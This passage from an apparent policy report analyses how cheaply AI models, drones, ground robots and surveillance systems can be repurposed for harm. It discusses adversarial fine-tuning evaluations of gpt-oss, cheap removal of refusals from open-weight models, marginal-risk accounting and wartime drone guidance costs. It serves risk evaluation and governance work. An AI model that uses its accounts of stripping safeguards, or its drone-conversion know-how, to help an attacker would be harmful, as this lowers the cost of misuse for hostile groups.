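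OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. With the same training, DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 might have scored higher, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. This makes it more credible that the addition was small. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the rivals could become with that training, so even a small addition to their capabilities could be dangerous.

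The best reply to these doubts is that OpenAI had more resources than almost any adversary. It used its most effective in-house techniques and the training system behind its reasoning models, and some of its biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. If such a team can't turn a model into a serious weapon, a small group with a few rented chips is unlikely to do so soon afterwards. The reply is strongest for hacking, because several methods all added very little, which is better evidence of a real limit than the failure of any one method.

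It is much less convincing for a state or a rival laboratory, whose resources may match OpenAI's. It also weakens with time, even for small groups. The weekend experiment with Evo 2 relied on an AI agent for most of the work and used fine-tuning code that wasn't yet public when Black's team did the original study. The weights of gpt-oss will stay the same while the tools for altering them improve, so the result from August 2025 is a poor guide to what a small group could do with the model in 2027.

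### Harm against spending

A test at a single large budget also doesn't show what an adversary could do with less money. Wallace and colleagues state how much their imagined adversary could spend, but not how much had been spent when each gain appeared. If the account of Kimi K2.5 is right, removing refusals can cost thousands of times less than a seven-figure budget. A reader who saw only "did not reach High with a seven-figure budget" would miss that.

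An evaluator can use one curve to report the repurposing cost for every threshold h. For a given actor, let P*(b) be the best harmful performance that any route gives for a budget of b or less. Then C(s, a, h) is the smallest b at which P*(b) reaches h. The table shows invented scores out of 100 for two models.

| Spending | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| $500 | 60 | 10 |
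| $50,000 | 65 | 30 |
| $1 million | 68 | 68 |

With a threshold of 70 and a budget of $1 million, both models pass the safety test with the same final score. But someone with $500 can get most of the way to that score with model A and make almost no progress with model B. A regulator who thinks a score of 60 is already dangerous would put the cost at no more than $500 for A and between $50,000 and $1 million for B. Model A's curve had nearly flattened when the budget ran out, but model B's was still rising quickly, so a slightly richer adversary might well take B past 70.

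A published curve would largely answer METR's complaint because readers could apply their own thresholds. OpenAI would still have to justify its own threshold, but others could judge the result without knowing it.

Researchers who study hacking by AI agents already draw curves like these. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) plots performance against computing budget and finds that small budgets can bring substantial gains. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) credits a model with solving a hacking challenge at a given budget only if it did so within that budget. In attack, success rises steadily with spending, while in defence the strongest models come close to their best after about 20 tool uses. A single success rate at a generous budget would hide that difference. Maiwald and colleagues scored their models only at intervals during fine-tuning, so they report the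 fine-tuning needed for recovery as a range, from the last score that fell short to the first that succeeded.

A curve still shows only the best routes that the evaluators found, so an adversary may do better at any budget. Dollars are also a poor measure of the other things a conversion needs. The $760 spent on Evo 2 does not include the wages of an AI engineer, and a person without that training might have failed with the same money. An evaluator could draw separate curves for different actors. Zhang recommends setting out the assumptions about each actor before testing begins, in a profile that covers technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This prevents a developer from responding to a bad result by choosing an adversary too weak to have achieved it.

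Evaluators can publish costs and scores without publishing their method. OpenAI described its training only in outline and kept the fine-tuned weights private, while Black and colleagues left some details out of their paper and share their code only on request. Withholding these details makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the evaluators missed a cheaper route, so an independent reviewer needs to see the full method, as METR did for part of OpenAI's work.

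## Fifth view: count only the danger a system adds

A system that is easy to turn to harm is less of a concern if the same actor can do the same harm just as easily with something else. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, people could still have downloaded a rival open-weight model, so OpenAI's comparison with those rivals affected its decision to release. Supporters of a fifth view want every assessment to include such a comparison and to count only marginal risk, the danger a system adds beyond what other available means already allow.

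Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for this view of large, general-purpose AI models with open weights. They ask how much such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies". For example, a language model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but if Wikipedia has the same information, withholding the model prevents very little.

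The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, used the same standard in its 2024 report on open weights. The report's *Background* chapter defines a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open weights that are already public. The agency wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than equally risky alternatives. It also reasoned that published weights are hard to take back, so a restriction works best on models that haven't been released yet.

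### Cost with and without the system

Let C₀(a, h) be the least that actor a would need to reach harm threshold h by any route that does not use system s. The added danger is the cost without the system minus the cost with it:

D(s, a, h) = C₀(a, h) − min{C₀(a, h), C(s, a, h)}.

The minimum makes D zero when a system is harder to convert than the alternatives, because the actor can ignore that system. If the actor had no other route, C₀ is infinite, and so is D for any system the actor can convert. When cost is a list, the evaluator subtracts item by item and may find that a system saves the actor 300 hours but no money.

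Suppose converting a search drone for surveillance costs a small group $3,000, and converting a rival drone already on the market costs $3,400. This view counts only the $400 that the search drone saves the group. Keeping the search drone off the market would stop only groups with at least $3,000 but less than $3,400 to spend. If the cheapest alternative cost $40,000, the same drone would save the group $37,000, though it would be no easier to convert.

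Like C, D depends on the actor. A state with its own surveillance drones gains nothing from this one, while a stalker may gain a lot. A closed AI model is also a poor substitute for an open one if its developer would notice the misuse and cut the user off.

The formula comes from a broader framework, in which Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what open models add, judge how easily society could defend itself, and state their assumptions. D covers only what open models add, and measures it in the attacker's costs. Even the full framework doesn't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

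The framework gave very different results for two kinds of misuse. For one of them, automated searches for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in early 2024, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI to find and fix the same flaws. AI models have become much better at hacking since then, so that judgement is out of date.

They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of people who have not consented. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share it with people who have no editing skills. Casper and colleagues later reported that modified open image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The existence of a substitute therefore proves little, since Photoshop could compete with these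 models on price but required more skill.

### Foreign availability in export law

American export law has applied similar reasoning for decades under the name "foreign availability". If buyers abroad can get an equally good product from someone else, an American control makes American sellers lose business without keeping the product from anyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* covers only national-security controls and requires a product to meet all four of its criteria.

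| Criterion | What officials must find | Examples of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, local advertisements |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Names of foreign makers, lists of parts and their origins |
| Sufficient quantity | Supply is large enough to make the US control ineffective | Proof of serial production, stock levels, market analyses |
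| Comparable quality | The item is alike in function, performance, service life and other relevant attributes | A sample, operating manuals, an independent laboratory's comparison |

One piece of evidence is rarely enough to meet any criterion. A company that is refused a licence has 90 days to argue that the product is available elsewhere. Companies and the department's technical advisory committees can also ask officials at any time to remove the control. The Commerce Secretary must decide on a company's claim within four months.

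If the claim succeeds, the Secretary removes the control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse the licence or the President overrides the finding on national-security grounds. An override lasts six months, with a possible extension of up to twelve. During that time the government must negotiate with the supplying countries to close off the alternative source, and the control ends if the talks fail.

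The procedure is dated, and its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. But the Bureau of Industry and Security still uses the reasoning, and cited "broad foreign availability" when it relaxed controls on short-endurance drones in January 2026.

An evaluator could borrow the criteria almost unchanged. Quantity matters for drones, because a foreign factory that makes 500 a year can't supply an army that wants 50,000, but it hardly matters for an open-weight model, which anyone can copy. "Comparable quality" would have to include ease of conversion, because a rival drone with the same range but locked software is no substitute for one that any owner can reprogram. The rules allow this because they include any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

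Another provision would be dangerous to borrow. When officials lift controls on a product because of its foreign availability, they also lift them on similar products that don't exceed its technical parameters. That makes sense if the parameters measure the danger, but a drone with less range and payload may well be easier to convert to harmful use.

### Ten small steps

The main objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose a harmful conversion costs $100,000 today, and a regulator allows any release that lowers the current cost by no more than 25%. If ten developers release systems one after another, and each lowers the current cost by 20%, the regulator allows every release, but the conversion ends up costing about $10,700.

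| Release | Cost before | Cost after | Fall caused by this release | Fall since the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100,000 | $80,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | $80,000 | $64,000 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | $64,000 | $51,200 | 20% | 49% |
| 5 | $40,960 | $32,768 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | $13,422 | $10,737 | 20% | 89% |

All ten pass, and together they cut the cost by about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The regulator never approved a reduction that large and might have refused it if one developer had asked for it all at once.

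Counting in dollars makes the later releases look even safer, since the first saves an attacker $20,000 and the tenth less than $2,700. But more people can usually afford a cheaper attack. If ten hostile groups can afford $100,000 and the number doubles each time the cost halves, the first release adds two or three groups and the tenth adds about 19. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Here the absolute number that matters is how many more groups could attack, and the dollars saved are a misleading measure of that.

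*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against earlier ones a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected. NTIA's requirement that a risk exceed that of weights already public has this weakness, although NTIA also says that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

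Counting only added danger can also miss harm when developers expect each other to release. Suppose two developers finish equally capable models in the same week, and either model would cut the cost from $100,000 to $20,000. If each expects the other to release, each can count its own added danger as zero. Both then release and the cost falls by 80%, but neither developer has counted any of that drop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the same danger, that each company will be reckless partly because it expects its competitors to be.

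The forum post *marginal risk is bs* takes the objection too far. It compares AI developers to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, but marginal accounting wouldn't excuse that laboratory. If ten others were just as careless, an eleventh would raise the monthly chance of at least one accident from 9.6% to 10.5%. The risks of accidents at separate laboratories add up, whereas an attacker who already has one suitable model may gain nothing from a second. Counting only added danger is therefore much easier to defend for misuse than for systems that could do harm by themselves.

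### Fixing the baseline or budgeting the total

One reply is to compare every release with the technology available on the same fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to build a baseline in which the attacker has no language model. Analysts estimate each step of an attack from historical rates, past cases and expert advice, then estimate it again assuming the attacker has one.

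With a fixed baseline, the last column of the table applies, and a 50% limit would stop the fourth release. However, a fixed baseline can't distinguish a release that adds danger from one that duplicates what is already public. Suppose regulators set a 40% limit only after the third release. An exact copy of the third system would fail, because the cost is already 49% below its starting point, yet blocking the copy would protect nobody. The baseline also becomes harder to estimate each year, as fewer people work without the tools it excludes.

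Another reply is to set a budget for the total. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget that limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute to its expected harm. To meet the objection, a regulator would need to extend the budget across many systems and developers. If the cost must not fall below $50,000, the first three releases use up nearly the whole budget, and the fourth is allowed to lower the cost by only about 2%. Developers would have a strong incentive to release early. Withdrawing an open model would not restore the budget, and a developer in a country outside the scheme could use up what was left.

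Export law includes a modest budget of this kind. Under the foreign availability rules, a series of individual licences must not add up to enough supply to defeat the control. The rules also count only foreign sources, so an American seller can't justify a sale by pointing to another American's. This can work because a single agency sees all the licence applications, but no agency has to approve every open-weight release.

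A regulator could instead limit capability itself, regardless of what else is available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests keeping open-weight models well below human expert level, perhaps at half of it. It may already be too late to set that limit for some skills. Zhang notes that the best open and closed models of August 2025 scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts on one test of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

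D is still useful despite these replies, because it is the right number for deciding what withholding one system would prevent. But reporting only D hides the whole trend, and the fall since a fixed date is the right number for deciding whether that trend is acceptable.

### Substitutes that nobody has tested

D also requires an estimate of C₀, but developers and researchers often assume that a substitute works as well without testing it. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete. They note that the studies' conclusions could still be correct, but the studies alone don't show that open models add risk. The same gap weakens claims that a model adds no risk. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

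Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which tested whether people had better access to information for biological attacks with a language model than with the internet alone. Neither found that the model made a significant difference. Those results apply to the models of the time and to finding information, which may not be the hardest part of such an attack.

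Black and colleagues found that a specialised public tool predicted immune escape better than their converted Evo 2 model did. An attacker with access to both would use the public tool, so for that task the release of Evo 2 added little or no danger.

C₀ is the cost of the best alternative after conversion, so a full comparison means converting the alternatives too. OpenAI did not do this, and few people do, probably because it may double or triple the work.

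Evidence of added risk may also arrive too late to inform a model's release. NTIA points out that most research covers models that are already public. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models can do.

### How developers and governments use the standard

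Given this uncertainty, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* (2024) advised the US government not to restrict open weights and to keep evaluating the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, is more cautious. It presents marginal risk as one possible approach, and warns that this risk is hard to estimate and that small increases can compound.

Some AI companies now compare their models' risk with that of competitors' models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but finds that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's policy lets it justify deployment by marginal risk relative to competitors. The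 same review scored every company below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. A company that can choose its baseline without disclosing it can make almost any release appear to add little risk.

Tse and colleagues propose basing the scrutiny of an open-weight model on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model level with them would get standard evaluations, and one well below them would need only a simplified check. This concentrates effort where a release is most likely to add new danger.

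The baseline also moves, because the best closed models keep improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts leading open models less than a year behind. A model that would need standard evaluations today could qualify for the simplified check in a year or two, even though it would be no harder to convert and the conversion tools would probably be better. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with fixed "red lines", which suspend a release regardless of what competitors have done, and with periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

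## Which part of a conversion is hard: civilian drones and ground robots in war

Supporters of the five views look for the difficulty in different parts of a conversion. Control lists cover the airframe and some sensors, buyer checks cover people, expert reviewers worry about published knowledge, and evaluators who fine-tune models work on software. If fitting the parts together takes most of the effort, a list of parameters won't cover that work. Publishing software matters less than reviewers fear if most of the effort goes into the airframe.

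The best field record of conversions comes from war. Soldiers and engineers have used civilian drones for military purposes since 2014, above all in Ukraine, and have reported prices, working times and failures. Many of the figures come from companies that sell drones, so the source of each one matters.

### Cheap airframes and scarce pilots

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a NATO-supported study for the French institute Ifri, traces how the drones changed. In spring 2022 Ukrainian troops used the DJI Mavic, a consumer camera drone, to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. This took almost no conversion, because the Mavic was already designed to film from the air. Troops also modified consumer drones for light strikes. From early 2023 the fighting shifted towards first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's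 camera. Drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and more than 70% by 2025.

Most of these drones are no longer converted consumer products. CSIS reports that Ukrainian manufacturers made 96.2% of the drones the country's forces used in 2024. They build new machines, often with the same kinds of motors, batteries and chips as civilian drones. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, gives a price of $448 for a common model that includes a guidance module. The module's maker says it adds 10% to the cost, so the drone would cost about $407 without it. Choussat (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, uses a round figure of $500 for an armed drone.

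An army that can buy huge numbers of drones at those prices gains very little from a civilian search drone's airframe. In the fifth view's terms, the cost of the alternative, C₀, is already low.

Once airframes were cheap, much of the remaining difficulty was in flying them well. Ukrainian soldiers call the Mavic the "iPhone of drones" because it steadies itself, whereas an FPV drone needs constant manual control. Operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed in only 10 to 15% of missions, while highly skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50%. An ordinary pilot therefore uses about seven to ten drones for each success, and a very good one uses two or three.

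### Terminal guidance and who counted the hits

Terminal guidance software steers a drone over the last stretch to its target, which a person has usually chosen. It reduces the need for skill and keeps working if jamming cuts the radio link. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module that costs $50 to $100 according to CSIS and roughly $70 according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Choussat gives about $500 for a similar module but doesn't name the product. The maker's 10% figure implies only about $41, perhaps because drone manufacturers buy in bulk.

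Claims about the module's benefit vary more than claims about its price. In September 2025, The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said the module made strikes two to four times as effective. A month later, DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* reported a gain of two to five times, for 10 to 20% more money.

| Reported success rate | Without guidance | With guidance | Where the figure comes from |
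| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One brigade, preliminary results | 20% | 80% | The manufacturer, quoted by Kyiv Independent |
| General range | 10 to 20% | 70 to 80% | CSIS, a study based on interviews with officials and manufacturers |
| Most missions with cheap FPV drones | 10 to 15% | No figure | Operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30 to 50% | No figure | Operators interviewed by CSIS |

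The two rows with a guided success rate agree closely, but they may not be independent, since The Fourth Law was also one of the companies that CSIS interviewed. The gain from guidance also depends on the pilot's skill. A guided success rate of 70–80% is roughly a five- to eightfold improvement for a pilot who succeeds 10–15% of the time without guidance, but only a 1.4- to 2.7-fold improvement for one who already succeeds 30–50% of the time. A brigade of beginners would therefore report a much larger benefit than a brigade of experts using identical modules.

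The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. A module that works only on the final approach can't help a drone that never gets there. Suppose that half of all drones reach the final approach and the module succeeds in 80% of those cases. Its maker could truthfully advertise an 80% success rate, but the army would see success on only 40% of all flights.

People with less to gain from selling AI targeting are less enthusiastic about it. Euromaidan Press quotes a soldier whose unit tested it and found it "raw, unfinished tech". The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and also called the technology "raw". He said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front, partly because operators struggled to get them close enough to a target. His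 criticism is fairly credible because he makes this kind of product himself. By contrast, The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* relays a Reuters interview with a pilot who credited the software with a hit at about 20 kilometres. That is good evidence that the software can help, but one hit isn't enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

More recently, in February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues wrote that even modest navigation and aiming software had raised hit rates above those of purely manual control. They gave no figure, so their work supports the makers' claims of an improvement but not its claimed size.

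Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones made that year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* likewise reported that only a small part of the fleet used the technology. An army at war would not normally ignore a fourfold gain for a tenth more money, so the early products were probably either worse than advertised or hard to produce and fit. By October 2025 the Kyiv Independent described simple terminal guidance as fairly standard on FPV drones, which suggests units had come to find it useful.

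The success rate matters more than the price of the module, because the average cost per success is the drone's price divided by its success rate.

| Drone | Price | Success rate | Average cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No module | $407 | 20% | $2,035 |
| Cheap module, fourfold gain | $448 | 80% | $560 |
| Cheap module, twofold gain | $448 | 40% | $1,120 |
| $500 module, twofold gain | $907 | 40% | $2,268 |

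The cheap module pays for itself even at the bottom of the maker's range, but the $500 module does so only if it improves success by more than about 2.2 times. An evaluator can't tell from a module's cost alone whether it makes a conversion cheaper.

Jamming can also be overcome without autonomy. Russia instead scaled up drones that a pilot controls through a long fibre-optic cable. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, told Euromaidan Press that this had worked far better than AI. The Institute for the Study of War points out that wire-guided weapons are decades old. An evaluator who had assessed only how hard it was to develop the autonomy software would have missed this simpler route.

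### Free software and expensive data

Flight software costs much less than it once did. CSIS describes a Ukrainian company that builds on an open-source autopilot, so its engineers don't have to write their own route planning and autonomous navigation. Other developers reuse open-source programs for recognising objects in video. According to Breaking Defense's (2025) summary of the CSIS study, Ukraine retrained free, publicly available AI models on its own data from the front.

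The data took much more work. A volunteer team that later joined Ukraine's defence ministry began by labelling footage from roadside cameras. When the front stabilised, that footage became less useful and the team had to start again with video from drones. Labelling took so many people that the ministry relied on volunteers and private companies. The team wrote common standards for them and built a separate data set for testing. Approved manufacturers can now train their models on selected parts of the collection inside a protected system.

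Ukraine has collected more than 2 million hours of combat footage, according to DroneXL. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that most of it came from cheap analogue cameras. She said models trained on it can distinguish tanks from people, but can't reliably distinguish Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones, or soldiers from civilians.

The American company Skydio had a starting point similar to the Zagreb search drone. It developed tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones to follow athletes, and later adapted it for military reconnaissance. Skydio's drones still did badly in Ukraine at first, because the older X2 model could not cope with Russian jamming. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement, the X10D. They made it resistant to jamming and raised the height at which it could navigate without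 GPS from 30 metres to 300. The company has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, although it designed the X10D mainly for commercial and public-safety customers.

An evaluator who examined only the tracking software in 2014 would have correctly judged what it could do but misjudged how soon a drone using it would work in a war.

### Fitting the parts together and keeping them working

A $70 module still has to work with a particular aircraft. CSIS reports that fitting one Ukrainian company's targeting kit to a drone takes several weeks to a month, because each new model needs manual adjustment. Kostiuk and colleagues say that guidance systems are tuned to specific airframes and that soldiers can't swap them in the field. The Fourth Law's module fits the most common FPV designs, so a standard drone takes less work than an unusual one.

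Most of this work is a one-time cost for each design rather than a cost for every drone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adapting a $70 module to one drone model takes $15,000 of engineering labour.

| Drones converted | Labour per drone | Labour and module per drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $1,500 | $1,570 |
| 100 | $150 | $220 |
| 10,000 | $1.50 | $71.50 |

For an army that orders 10,000 drones, labour adds little to the cost of each one, so its officials can accurately say that guidance costs about $70 per drone. For someone who wants ten drones, the module is less than a twentieth of the cost.

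Reports on training differ because they cover different people. CSIS says soldiers can learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, but these operators only have to learn a finished product. Kostiuk and colleagues, who conclude that "the training cycles cannot be shortened", describe teams that have to improvise, repair and improve the product as conditions change. The software has moved skill from the pilot to the engineer, so an evaluator who timed only the pilot would wrongly conclude that the skill was no longer necessary.

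The engineers are needed for as long as the other side keeps adapting. Decoys and camouflage change, so developers have to retrain their models on recent footage. The Institute for the Study of War described a January 2024 video in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons about drones and AI can become outdated within weeks.

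The definition of repurposing cost needs to include how long the system must keep meeting the harm threshold. A threshold such as "eight successes in ten trials" describes performance on one day. If the threshold is eight in ten for three months against opponents who adapt, the cost has to include three months of data collection and engineering. For drones in war, the total may be much more than the cost of the first working version.

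### Robots and drones that carry supplies

Logistics machines are harder to evaluate because they look harmless but already do much of what a weapon carrier has to do. Heavy drones in Ukraine serve as both bombers and supply aircraft, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Agricultural drones have much in common with them, since a crop sprayer also has to lift a heavy load and follow a planned route. Converting one would therefore require little work on the airframe. But a sprayer that works well over a farm may fail under jamming, so its published lifting capacity is a poor guide to how much other work the conversion would take.

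Ground robots show more clearly which layers transfer. Ukrainian troops use the TerMIT, a tracked robot made by TENCORE, to deliver supplies and evacuate wounded people. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) includes a photograph of the same robot fitted with a combat module. The physical-effect layer can evidently change while the vehicle stays the same.

Prices don't reveal how much such a change costs. Kostiuk and colleagues list the main types of ground robot in Ukraine.

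| Role | Price range |
| --- | --- |
| Carrying supplies | $3,000 to $95,000 |
| Evacuating casualties | $20,000 to $70,000 |
| Scouting | $8,000 to $25,000 |
| Strike | $50,000 to $70,000 |
| Several roles, with interchangeable equipment | $30,000 to over $100,000 |

The price range for supply robots contains the range for strike robots. Subtracting one price from another would be misleading anyway, because the machines also differ in size and quality. The study gives an average of $700,000 per system, which is very hard to reconcile with its own list. The multi-role robots are more informative because their makers designed them to change equipment, and so have already done some of the conversion work for the buyer.

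Driving is the difficult part for ground robots. Most still need an operator, and the link to the operator often fails. Shellfire and wreckage keep changing the terrain, so training AI models to navigate it is slow and expensive. In March 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation on land. By late August 2026, TerMIT robots with TENCORE's navigation module, the AI KIT, had completed a 17-hour route during a combat mission. TENCORE calls the mission the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles.

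Nearly everything known about the module's performance comes from TENCORE. Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) reports that the company has delivered more than 20 kits and scheduled another 210. The 30% in the title is the share of equipment the module has supposedly saved, a military commander's figure that TENCORE's chief executive passed on without explaining how it was calculated. In that November article, the chief executive said a robot could continue its mission after losing all communications and positioning data. Three weeks later, the company told Militarnyi that it was still working on movement without an operator, communications or GPS, and that most missions customers had asked for needed this ability. The module can probably handle some interruptions but not a whole journey alone.

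The module uses an obstacle's size and general nature to determine whether it blocks the path, without identifying it. This software is equally useful to a robot carrying food and a robot carrying a weapon. As makers of delivery and rescue robots improve their navigation, they will also make a harmful conversion easier, even if they never change the physical-effect layer.

### Whether integration is the last barrier

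Full autonomy would remove the remaining human tasks of finding and choosing the target. CSIS concluded in March 2025 that it was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. In June the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using AI drones at scale, and that Ukraine lacked computing power, AI specialists and investment. The Kyiv Independent added that a small drone can carry only a small computer. In September 2026 *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, still reported that the technology could not fully replace the operator.

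These accounts do not rule out exceptions. The Institute for the Study of War also describes a Russian drone that reportedly selected its own targets and could strike them without human approval. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of them a day in May 2025, apparently as tests. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent in mid-2025 that he expected single demonstrations of full autonomy by the end of the year. By October he thought such demonstrations were already feasible, but said "massive deployment" was not in sight. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how reliably such drones work and for what purpose.

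Choussat argues that for indiscriminate use, the only remaining barrier is integrating existing navigation, sensing and guidance into one small machine. He considers the underlying technology ready or very nearly ready. He accepts that armies still need people to distinguish friends from enemies and to see through camouflage. An attacker who does not care who gets hurt has no such need, so most of the difficulties that CSIS and the Institute for the Study of War describe would disappear for them.

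Choussat is right that the harm threshold changes which tasks matter. Bondar points out that models can't tell soldiers from civilians, but this is a serious obstacle for an army that wants to spare civilians, not for an attacker who doesn't care. Choussat may well also be right that integration is the remaining barrier, but the Ukrainian record suggests it is harder than "only integration" implies. Professional teams need weeks to fit one guidance kit to a new drone, and that kit does a much simpler job than a complete system would. One manufacturer still found the technology raw after almost two years of tests. Choussat's evidence is component prices and demonstrations of separate abilities, which can't show how often a complete system would work.

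A classification from the British defence institute RUSI helps explain why both readings can be partly correct. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (February 2024) divides lethal autonomous weapons into three tiers.

| Tier | Description | Likelihood of spread | Impact | Who could have it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum viable product | Homemade, from commercially available technology | Highest | Limited for a single weapon, greater in large numbers | Non-state groups, if they see a benefit |
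| Military off the shelf | Finished military systems with a high degree of autonomy | High, but slightly lower | Higher, especially in large numbers | Anyone with enough money |
| Boutique | Complex systems for specific, well-identified threats | Low at present | Highest | The wealthiest states |

Choussat describes something close to a minimum viable product, which RUSI says is often fragile. The main difficulty at this level is getting the parts to work together at all. CSIS and the Institute for the Study of War ask whether autonomous drones can do a soldier's job on a defended battlefield, which is nearer to the middle tier. The main difficulties there are obtaining data and specialists and adapting the system constantly. A boutique system also requires developing and maintaining very complex equipment, which few countries can afford.

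RUSI's tiers are too broad to serve as harm thresholds by themselves. A "minimally functioning" weapon could succeed one time in 20 or one time in two, and the cost of reaching those rates may differ greatly.

RUSI also argues that autonomous weapons will spread only where they give the user an advantage. In early 2024 it judged that advanced conventional weapons were still better in many areas than those in the two lower tiers. Russia's success with cable-controlled drones fits that judgement.

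### How far wartime prices apply to small groups

The $448 drone is cheap partly because companies, charities and soldiers support its development and use. Ukraine's defence technology agency, Brave1, works with more than 2,000 start-ups and smaller companies. Charities have helped train hundreds of thousands of military personnel. Soldiers tell engineers what failed, and engineers can test repairs openly. A small group would have to do without nearly all of this, and its test flights could attract attention. It would also spread the integration labour over only a few drones, which raises the cost of each, as in the ten-drone row of the invented example.

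For some purposes, though, wartime experience overstates the difficulty of a conversion. Much of the work in Ukraine has gone into overcoming jamming, camouflage and decoys, and Skydio's main problem was jamming. A group that expects none of these defences could skip some of that work. It could also skip most of the integration if somebody sold it a finished system or published software that already worked on a common drone. RUSI expects military systems to reach non-state groups that can pay for them.

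Wartime figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a small group would need. The figures for software and airframes apply best to such a group, because open-source software is free to everyone and consumer airframes are sold at prices anyone can check. The price of a guidance module applies only to people who can buy one. The figures for integration and data are the least applicable, because an army spreads those costs over thousands of drones and often leaves them out of the price it quotes. To estimate them for a small group, an evaluator would have to give a team of similar size and skill a fixed budget and record how far it got.

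## Surveillance systems that can serve harm without modification

Many surveillance systems can be used for harm without modification, so giving a team a fixed budget to convert them and measuring how far it gets is not a good test. Station cameras that recognise the faces of lost children will also recognise protest organisers if the operator loads different photographs. The operator can make this change, or send the matches to another office, without altering the software.

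The definition of latent capacity covers surveillance systems that can serve harm without modification, because it includes changes of use as well as modifications. The formula for repurposing cost also covers them, because one of the routes in R(s, a) is to use the system as supplied. If that route already reaches the harm threshold, the actor needs no engineering, but still needs access to the system, data about the people it should find, and either the authority to look for them or a way to avoid notice.

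The effort needed to turn these systems to harm differs enormously between actors. The police force that runs the station cameras already has access, can take photographs from an identity register, and may need only a signed order. A stalker needs a photograph and an employee's login. The effort required can also change overnight, even if the cameras stay the same. An emergency law could reduce it for the police force from prohibitive to an afternoon's work, and a court could raise it again a month later.

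### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

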